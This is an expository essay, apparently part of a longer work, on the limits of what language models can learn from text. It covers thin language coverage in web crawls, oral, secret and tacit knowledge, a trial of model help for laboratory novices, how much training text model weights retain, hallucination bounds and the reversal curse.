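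Web crawls contain far fewer pages in most languages than in the large ones. In a crawl from July 2026, 40.6 percent of the pages were in English and 0.7 percent were in Persian, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (2026) gives 0.013 percent for Kyrgyz, 0.010 percent for Tagalog and 0.009 percent for Khmer. At that rate, the crawl has about 4,000 English pages for every page in Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines. But language is only an approximate guide to whose culture a corpus contains. People in the Philippines mostly use English online, so a model can learn more about Filipino life than this ratio suggests.

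Some of the imbalance between languages comes from the crawl rather than the web itself. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. OBDILCI, an observatory of online languages, estimates that English accounts for only 19 to 26 percent of web pages. Part of the gap between the crawl and this estimate may come from multilingual websites, because a crawler can easily miss their versions in other languages. If this estimate is right, developers could obtain much more text in other languages by searching for it.

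The smallest languages are harder to cover. Common Crawl labels pages with software that recognizes 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. Its volunteers have been collecting the addresses of websites in other languages since October 2024. At one count, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, while the archive holds billions of pages.

### Knowledge that people pass on by speech

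For most of the world's languages, the main problem is that little text exists. According to *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement*, half of humanity speaks one of about 25 languages, while only 0.1 percent speaks one of about 3,500 others. Many of the communities that speak these smaller languages pass on their knowledge mainly by speech.

In *The forest of knowledge under global change*, Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026) collected 90,536 reports of how people in the Amazon basin use native plants, from 700 publications dating from 1504 to 2023. The reports cover 5,796 species, including more than a third of the region's known seed plants. Half of the about 400 Indigenous groups that live or have lived in the region do not appear in this literature. Five groups account for 47 percent of the reports, and Ecuador has nearly twice as many reports as Brazil, the next best-documented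 country. The record therefore depends heavily on where researchers went. It also depends on what they asked about, since they reported medicinal uses almost three times as often as food uses.

In these records, 74 percent of the plant uses appear in only one culture. The real figure is probably lower, because a use that several peoples know will look unique if researchers have asked only one of them. But an earlier study found a similar share elsewhere. According to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction*, more than 75 percent of the 12,495 medicinal plant uses examined in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea were known in only one language.

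Cámara-Leret and colleagues also estimated how much knowledge of plant uses would be lost if the Amazon's threatened languages died out, assuming the worst case, in which all the knowledge people hold in a language disappears with it. The number of known plant uses would fall by 26 percent, or by 61 percent if every report that did not name a language also came from a threatened one. Evidence from Papua New Guinea suggests that knowledge and language often decline together. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that students who spoke their Indigenous language less well also knew less about birds and the uses of plants. Most local names for plants and animals have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's common language, so a student who loses the name may have no other word for the species.

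The 26 percent covers only published uses, which could survive in print. Cámara-Leret and colleagues have made their dataset public, so a developer could add it to a corpus now. But the dataset lacks the knowledge of half of the region's Indigenous groups. Once the last speakers who have that knowledge die, neither people nor models will be able to learn it from them.

### Private and secret records

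Much digital text is unavailable to developers for legal or practical reasons. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about one quadrillion tokens in total, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about the same amount. Each total is roughly twice their median estimate for the indexed web. They doubt that developers will make much use of this text, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy, the writing is probably of lower quality, and competing companies control different parts of it.

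Other private records matter more for technical ability. Manufacturers know which settings ruin a batch and which suppliers' materials fail, but publishing this would help their competitors. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so successful ones are overrepresented in the journals a model trains on.

AI companies keep some of their own knowledge out of public text. OpenAI and Google did not publish the size of the datasets behind GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so outsiders had to estimate it from the computing power used. Three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for copying their books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic gave them a spreadsheet of the data mixtures it had used in training, then took it back. A language model can learn from public text how language models are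 trained in general, but not which mixtures the leading companies found to work best, unless somebody publishes them.

Governments keep some knowledge secret by law, such as the detailed design of nuclear weapons. How much secrecy limits a model depends partly on whether other people can work out the same thing. In the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, devised public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, but the agency did not reveal this until 1997. By 1977 university researchers in the United States had independently found and announced the same methods, so the secret left no lasting gap in the public record. Mathematicians could rediscover these methods by thinking, but measurements from a nuclear test are much harder to recover that way, and so is knowledge of plants that people acquired through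 centuries of trial and error.

### New supplies of old text

Developers have recovered some of what the open web leaves out. The District Court's order describes how Anthropic tried to collect "all the books in the world". In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find books by other means. His team bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

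The seven million pirated copies equal about 5 percent of Google's count of the world's books. The true coverage was lower because the collection had duplicates, including five copies of one of the novels in the lawsuit. But the collection was about seven times as large as Harvard's release, and it included recent books that copyright kept out of Harvard's.

Anthropic trained on only part of what it collected. Its engineers tried different selections, and each of the two training mixtures the court describes included only a fraction of the scanned books. They wanted good writing as well as accurate facts and clear analysis. This differs from trying to preserve as much knowledge as possible, because a badly written manual might contain information that no well-written book does.

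The judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to use pirated copies to build a permanent library. At least under this ruling, a company with enough money could buy and scan printed books without asking each author. It could also pay publishers for digital copies. According to the order, another large technology company had done so, and Publishers Weekly suggests that this may refer to deals with HarperCollins or Wiley. Licences could also provide text that websites now block crawlers from collecting.

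Speech-recognition software can also transcribe lectures, interviews and oral histories, which gives a model access to things people have said but never written. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the video on the web is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice their median estimate for indexed text. Transcription works less well for small languages, where it would be most useful, because the software learns from recordings with accurate transcripts, and those languages have few of them. A transcript also leaves out whatever the speaker showed without describing, and nobody has recorded most of what craftspeople know.

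Private records can reach a model without entering the training corpus. A manufacturer can let a model read maintenance logs that it would never give to an AI developer, to help find the cause of a fault. For the owner of the records, this use of in-context learning largely makes up for their absence from the training data, provided the model can find the relevant passages and understand them. It doesn't help outsiders, and it can't supply experience that nobody wrote down.

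### General competence and local knowledge

The losses are enormous as a share of all text, but probably much smaller as a share of what a generally educated person would want to know. Thousands of books and web pages explain arithmetic, the germ theory of disease and how an electric motor works. A model can miss nearly all of these explanations and still learn the subjects from the rest, and it can use in Khmer what it learned in English. The experiment in which a tenth of the crawl was enough for the best performance supports this view, as does the court's finding that Anthropic could have trained its models without books, though only by spending more on such things as staff writers and computing.

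Knowledge that only a few people ever had lacks this redundancy. General tests will rarely include questions about which vine a particular Amazonian people uses against fever, or why a particular factory's glue fails in wet weather, so a model can score highly without being able to answer either. A person who needs the answer will find that model useless, or worse than useless if it produces a plausible guess. Villalobos and colleagues say they did not examine which economically or scientifically valuable skills lack suitable data.

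How much this matters for the inheritance reply depends on whether an AI is compared with one person or with humanity as a whole. No single person has read the unpublished tablets or knows the secrets of every company, so an AI without this knowledge is at no disadvantage against any individual. It is at a disadvantage against humanity as a whole, because someone does know these things and can use them or tell others. The disadvantage will be greatest in unfamiliar places and specialized industries, where success depends on details that few outsiders have learned. Franklin's men, for example, had a library on board but didn't know how to hunt seals as the Netsilik did.

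## Skills that practitioners have but do not write down

Even a corpus that contained every document in the world would lack what people know but have never put into words. The sociologist Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have such knowledge, which Polanyi called tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Whether Levy is right to doubt that a library would be enough for an AI depends on how much human skill is tacit, and on why it has stayed unwritten.

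### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, which brings the wheels back underneath. For a given lean, physics gives the radius of the curve that keeps the bicycle balanced:

r = v² / (g tan θ)

Here r is the radius, v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and θ is the angle of lean. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 10 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at twice that speed. Cyclists make this adjustment without knowing the formula, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it would not help a beginner, who can't do the calculation while falling.

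Sometimes people can't use a rule even after someone has written it down. In other cases, nobody has written anything. If that is only because nobody has tried, people could still write the knowledge down, and the next model could learn from the result. But more documents won't help if the knowledge can't be put into writing.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, because they want to keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it or don't realize that a learner needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collins argues that it stays tacit only because human brains are too slow to follow the rules consciously, and engineers have built robots that balance a bicycle by calculation. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A cyclist in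 traffic has to know when a driver's glance means "go ahead", and this varies between countries and changes over time. According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins believes that individuals draw on this shared knowledge to do things that depend on social context, and that animals and machines cannot do these things.

Language models provide some evidence against the claim about machines. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, had earlier used algebra to show how many unstated rules people follow. A student has to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital X may mean something else, and that x can stand for a different number in the next problem. Collins wrote that a list of all such rules would come to resemble a list of every past use of x, which could not guide future use. A language model trains on something very like that list, yet models routinely solve equations that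 nobody has written before, having learned the conventions from examples. At least some collective tacit knowledge can therefore be passed on through text, although conventions that people follow only face to face may leave much less trace in writing.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Levy's disagreement with Jason Stanley, over whether knowing how is reducible to knowing facts, continues an older dispute. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing facts and can't be reduced to it. He rejected the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering a relevant truth and then applying it, as if a chef had to recite the recipe before cooking. People can consider a truth well or badly. If doing anything well required considering a truth first, then considering that truth well would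 require considering another, and so on without end.

Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in a 2001 paper, *Knowing How*, that people don't have to consider a fact before using it. Someone who knows that a door opens with a push usually just pushes. They also note that "she knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammar as "she knows where to find a bicycle", which clearly reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, she knows how to ride if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. They think knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it, because a pianist who has lost both arms may still know how to play.

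Someone could point to a cyclist, truly say "That is a way for me to ride", and still fall off when they tried it. Stanley and Williamson therefore also require the rider to think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, as a person does when guiding their own movements. Critics object that this requirement brings back what Ryle said made skill different from knowledge of facts.

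If Ryle is right, reading facts is never enough for skill. Stanley and Williamson hold that all skill is knowledge of facts, but this does not imply that text could convey all of it. A skilled person may be able to express some of these facts only by doing the thing and saying "like this", and someone reading those words cannot see the movement.

The dispute also assumes that the learner receives statements and has to turn them into action, whereas pretraining changes how a model continues a text. A follower of Ryle could agree that this gives the model knowing-how in writing or arithmetic, even if it does not know how to ride a bicycle. For most skills, then, it is more useful to look at what happened when people tried to learn them from documents.

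### Lasers that nobody could build from the literature

Collins investigated this in the early 1970s, taking as his case the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The hard part of building one is passing an even electrical discharge through the gas without causing a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first operated the laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique.

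Several laboratories had tried to build the laser using only written sources, including unpublished reports, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The British laboratories learned by visiting a laboratory with a working laser, telephoning it or hiring someone who had worked there. After a visit they often failed again, then made more visits and calls. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a successful laser, but could not make it work and gave up. Yet anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

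Some of the missing information was relational, meaning that it went unshared because of relations between scientists. A scientist at Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Universities feared that better-equipped rivals would take their ideas, so some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about.

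In other cases, the builders themselves did not know what mattered. Another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which scientists then thought unimportant. A scientist at Origin noticed this only through long experience. The metal electrodes, by contrast, needed less precision than one laboratory implied. It provided equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be very precise, which a British laboratory found impossibly difficult. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

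Collins leaves open the possibility that someone could build the laser from documents, and notes that a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built the laser first. A later article was far more thorough and included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, one American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. The laser is therefore good evidence that scientific papers omit a lot, but weaker evidence that all written descriptions must.

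### Bombs and Fogbank

Nuclear weapons raise the same question on a much larger scale. According to an article in The Independent, physicists in the American wartime bomb project at first expected that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

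MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on such history and on designers' recollections in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They conclude that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who started again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

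Documents can still be useful. In an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used public sources to design a bomb that experts judged credible. They did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test the engineering skills that had proved demanding at Los Alamos. It is also easier to reinvent something when you already know it is possible.

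The United States made Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, in the 1980s and later dismantled most of the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, needed more Fogbank for its W76 warhead, it struggled to make it. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) put the resulting delay at a year and the extra cost at $69 million.

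In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten how to make the material, but accepted that the loss of experienced staff had made the work harder. GAO also blamed poor management. The new factory opened about a year late, almost exactly the length of the warhead's delay, and the agency had not made full use of a small pilot plant where it could have practised.

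TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an account from a Los Alamos journal of how staff tried to remake Fogbank. They reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new material turned out purer than the old. The weapon needed the impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. If the original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, they could not have recorded its importance. An apprentice could have learned to include it only by picking up the habits that happened to produce it. The new staff eventually found the answer through tests, and a model with all the surviving records would probably have needed tests too.

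### A trial with novices in a laboratory

These cases all predate language models, which can answer questions at any hour and explain a document in several ways. The most direct test of whether this helps people acquire practical skills is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It examined whether models could help novices with laboratory work that could be misused, so its five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

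The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using models. They then worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with as many attempts as they liked. They received safety training and were told each goal, but they had no instructions and had to work out which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

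The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, which is one success rate divided by the other, was therefore:

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio below 1 favours the internet group, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

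The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models would multiply the success rate in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit, and the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 percent. People with models also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

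Whether a task relied on written or tacit knowledge did not neatly predict how much models helped. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. But 55.3 percent of the internet group and 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, and the group with models did so about six days sooner on average. Models helped least with a task that involved analysing DNA sequences, where they often made mistakes. These were mistakes with written information, so better models could avoid them without learning anything tacit.

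Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that demonstrations mattered. Those who had models also came to see them as less useful over the weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may convey some laboratory skills better than text does. They also suspect that novices did not know how to use the models well or recognize wrong answers. For example, forty percent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on one.

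Neither group had a teacher, so the trial measured how much a model helps novices who already have the internet. It can't show how much either group lost by having no experienced person in the room. It also tested what novices did with the models' help, not the information the models could provide. The newest models that participants used came out in August 2025, and AI companies have since released far more capable ones. Even for models of that period, the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. People with more practice, or models linked to laboratory equipment, might do much better.

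### Learning a skill from its traces

People with tacit knowledge leave evidence of it. Official manuals omit a lot, but users add corrections in online forums, often after something has gone wrong. Machine logs record settings, and video shows movements that a writer would leave out. Some records are nearly as complete as those of Go games. A novel, for example, is the whole finished work, even if its author could not explain how to write one.

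A model can pick up rules that nobody stated if the record contains the skilled work itself. English speakers say "a big red bus" and hardly ever "a red big bus", though few could give the rule, and models learned the same order from examples. Sometimes a model can also put such a pattern into words. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models further on examples of risky economic choices that were never described as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as bold or risk-seeking. The researchers had designed the data, and its simple pattern was much easier to find than a craftsman's judgement. But the result shows that models can recover knowledge from many documents together even when no single document contains it.

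This works only if the records capture differences in the factor that matters. A language model that read a hundred accounts of TEA lasers might have noticed that the electrical transformer mattered if each account recorded which one was used and whether the laser worked. Reading a thousand accounts would not have helped if none of them included the transformer.

Demonstrations can teach what a text leaves out, but observers can miss steps that a written sentence could have told them. Levy describes how members of the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1861, tried to live on nardoo, a plant that Aboriginal people had shared with them. They ground the seeds and mixed them with water, as they had seen done, but missed the roasting that came first. The badly prepared food deprived them of vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths.

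Robots can learn from demonstrations too. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a person guides a robot's arms through a task many times while the system records what the cameras see and how the arms move, so nobody has to explain the skill. Training then makes the person's actions more probable, as pretraining does with the next token, but the model predicts from the robot's observations instead of earlier text. However, small mistakes take the robot into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it has no example to follow and makes larger mistakes. A robot that goes wrong in only 1 percent of steps has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). Developers reduce this problem by also recording how people recover from mistakes.

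The method has worked for some delicate skills. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues trained a surgical robot on demonstrations of part of a gallbladder removal. Without human help, the robot clipped and cut the correct vessels in all eight pig gallbladders they tested it on, though more slowly than a surgeon. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or bleeding. Also in 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though not reliably.

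Once a robot has learned a skill in this way, its owner can copy the weights to another robot of the same design. The British laser builders had to visit one another because their skill was held by people, and Fogbank's makers took theirs with them when they retired. A robot's skill could outlast its teachers even if nobody put it into words. But somebody has to demonstrate the skill first, on equipment that records enough of what they do, and a camera may not capture a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull.

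## What a model retains from its training text

A developer could delete the corpus after training and the model would work as before. Anything it can reproduce from those documents is in its weights, which take up far less space than the corpus. Training is therefore a form of lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a small file that keeps the shapes and colours but permanently loses fine detail.

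To compress a text with a language model, a computer records only what the model failed to predict. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), which is the token's loss in different units. In the manioc example, the word "cyanide" takes 15.6 bits before training and 0.15 bits once the model has learned the fact. A computer can restore the text perfectly from the model and the recorded bits, but without those bits it gets something that reads like the text and may differ in any detail that the weights do not hold.

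### How much the weights can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options, so it carried 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The reduction in the number of bits needed to encode the sequences, given the model's predictions, therefore measures how much it has stored. As the number of training sequences increased, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights.

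Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier measured how much models retain from facts instead of random strings. They wrote short biographies of up to 20 million invented people with random personal details. The information in each detail depends on the number of possible values. There were 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 subjects of study (6.6), 263 employers (8.0) and two pronouns (1). One biography therefore contains about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. They used the accuracy of a model's predictions to calculate the least information its weights must hold. This was about 2 bits per weight after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording.

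Neither figure is a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that had to memorize random labels. Still, 2 to 3.6 bits gives a reasonable range for a rough calculation about a model with a trillion weights:

1 trillion × 2 to 3.6 bits = 2 to 3.6 trillion bits ≈ 250 to 450 gigabytes

A corpus the size of Llama 3's, with 15 trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each, takes up 60,000 gigabytes. The weights could hold between 0.4 and 0.75 percent of that, or one bit for every four to eight tokens. This is a calculated estimate that assumes results from very small models apply to one many thousands of times larger.

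The same capacity looks much larger when measured in facts instead of pages. The details in each invented biography take 48 bits, so 2 trillion bits could hold the details of about 40 billion biographies, roughly five for every person alive. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion weights could store. Most of a corpus's size comes from repetition and from different wordings of the same thing, which a model can lose without losing the knowledge.

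Compression can help a model learn general rules. A rule for adding numbers takes less space than a long table of sums, and it also works for sums that are not in the table. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text, small models at first memorized individual passages. Once the text contained more information than the weights could hold, the models stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new ones. With enough deduplicated text, they could complete training passages word for word about as often as passages from outside the training set, which they did because the text was predictable and not because they had stored it.

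### Why rare facts go first

A model can't derive an isolated fact, such as the birth date of a minor official, from a general rule. If storing a fact saves 10 bits each time it appears, a fact that appears 10,000 times in the corpus saves 100,000 bits, while one that appears once saves 10, though both take up the same space in the weights. Repeated mentions also keep pushing the weights in the same direction, whereas the effect of a single mention can disappear as the model trains on other text.

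In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The researchers then mixed the biographies with useless text, so that only one token in eight came from a useful biography. With 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. With 1,000 exposures, they still stored about three quarters as much. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address would mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. Developers therefore have a good reason to filter web text heavily, even though their filters also remove some rare knowledge.

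*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in models trained on real text. The researchers took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

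People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second version did much worse on questions for which many documents had been removed. Both versions did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

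*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Mallen and colleagues, measured a subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular subjects in a set of 14,000 questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15 percent, and a version of GPT-3 that was probably about thirty times larger scored 19 percent. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did improve on rare facts, but so slowly that BLOOM would have needed more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people who could read the source. Elsewhere their paper gives 10¹⁵, which is still at least a thousand times the size of a trillion-weight model.

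These forecasts now look too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. They gave each model the start of a Wikipedia passage, up to just before the fact, and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the responses to either task were correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of those from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of missing facts fell from 85 percent in the model with 1 billion weights to 23 percent in the one with 27 billion.

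This test is easier than the trivia questions of 2022 because the opening of a passage is a strong hint. Wikipedia is also an unusually favourable source, because developers value it highly and other websites repeat its content. Even a little-visited Wikipedia page is likely to be better represented in a corpus than the only published report of how one Amazonian people uses a plant. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialized and cultural knowledge.

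### Errors that perfect memory would not prevent

Even a model that forgot nothing would make mistakes if it always gave an answer. A plausible but false statement from a model is called a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that, for a certain kind of fact, the rate of hallucination after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

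The proof builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample misses. Suppose a naturalist records 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in the record. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet recorded is 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20 percent of further such statements would concern people whose birthday is missing from the corpus. A model that imitates the corpus will give birthdays for these people too, and each guess has about one chance in 365 of being right.

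In the 2025 version, this inequality holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training statements that are the only one about their subject, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model could otherwise lower its loss by simply scaling its probabilities up or down. With 20 percent of birthdays appearing once, 364 wrong dates for each person and 100 million statements, the bound is:

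0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

A well-calibrated model would therefore be wrong at least 18 percent of the time.

The result depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the corpus helps predict them. This is roughly true of birthdays but not of sums or chemical reactions. The questions must mention people about as often as the corpus does. The proof also assumes that every training statement is true and that each fact can be written in only one way, but Kalai and colleagues expect more errors without these two assumptions. In an experimental test, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns focused on the general relationship between single mentions, calibration and error, because the exact numbers varied greatly across models and datasets.

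The bound would apply even to a program that stored every statement perfectly, since all of that program's errors would be about people the corpus left out. A real model also makes errors because it forgets, and the bound does not measure those.

A model can avoid the errors the bound requires by saying "I don't know". A program that answers only the questions in a fixed database, and declines all others, never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the sense the proof uses, so δ is large and the bound no longer requires any errors. Pretraining discourages declining to answer, but later training can encourage it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had too little reason to encourage it, because nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it.

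One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it would do better to decline and score 0. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, already penalizes wrong guesses more heavily than declining to answer.

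Declining too often makes a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8 percent of questions, but Llama declined more of the rest and hallucinated on 30 percent of questions, compared with 59 percent for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each declined about half the questions. A refusal can also contain errors. In *PhantomBench* (2026), researchers asked models about things that do not exist, checked 64 responses in which the model had declined to answer, and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them.

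### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A model can also fail to produce a fact that is in its weights. The best-known example is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. They worded each fact in 30 ways but always kept the name and the description in the same order. When later given a description, GPT-3 supplied the name 96.7 percent of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

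A similar gap appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 percent of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked to name the child of each of those parents, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to protect people's privacy, which could explain some failures, but models without such training showed the same pattern.

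The likely cause is the order of words in the training text. When a model trains on a sentence that names Cruise and then his mother, its weights change so that his name makes hers more likely, but the sentence doesn't require the model to predict his name from hers. People usually write about a film star's mother in this order, so even a huge corpus may contain very few examples of the reverse order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified transformer, training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero.

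To remedy this, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, proposed training on each text twice, forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. Another remedy is to hide words throughout a text and train the model to restore them from the surrounding text. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this helped only if the training made the model predict the name it would later need to recall. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. These methods improve recall, but they may do so by teaching the model two facts where a person would learn one.

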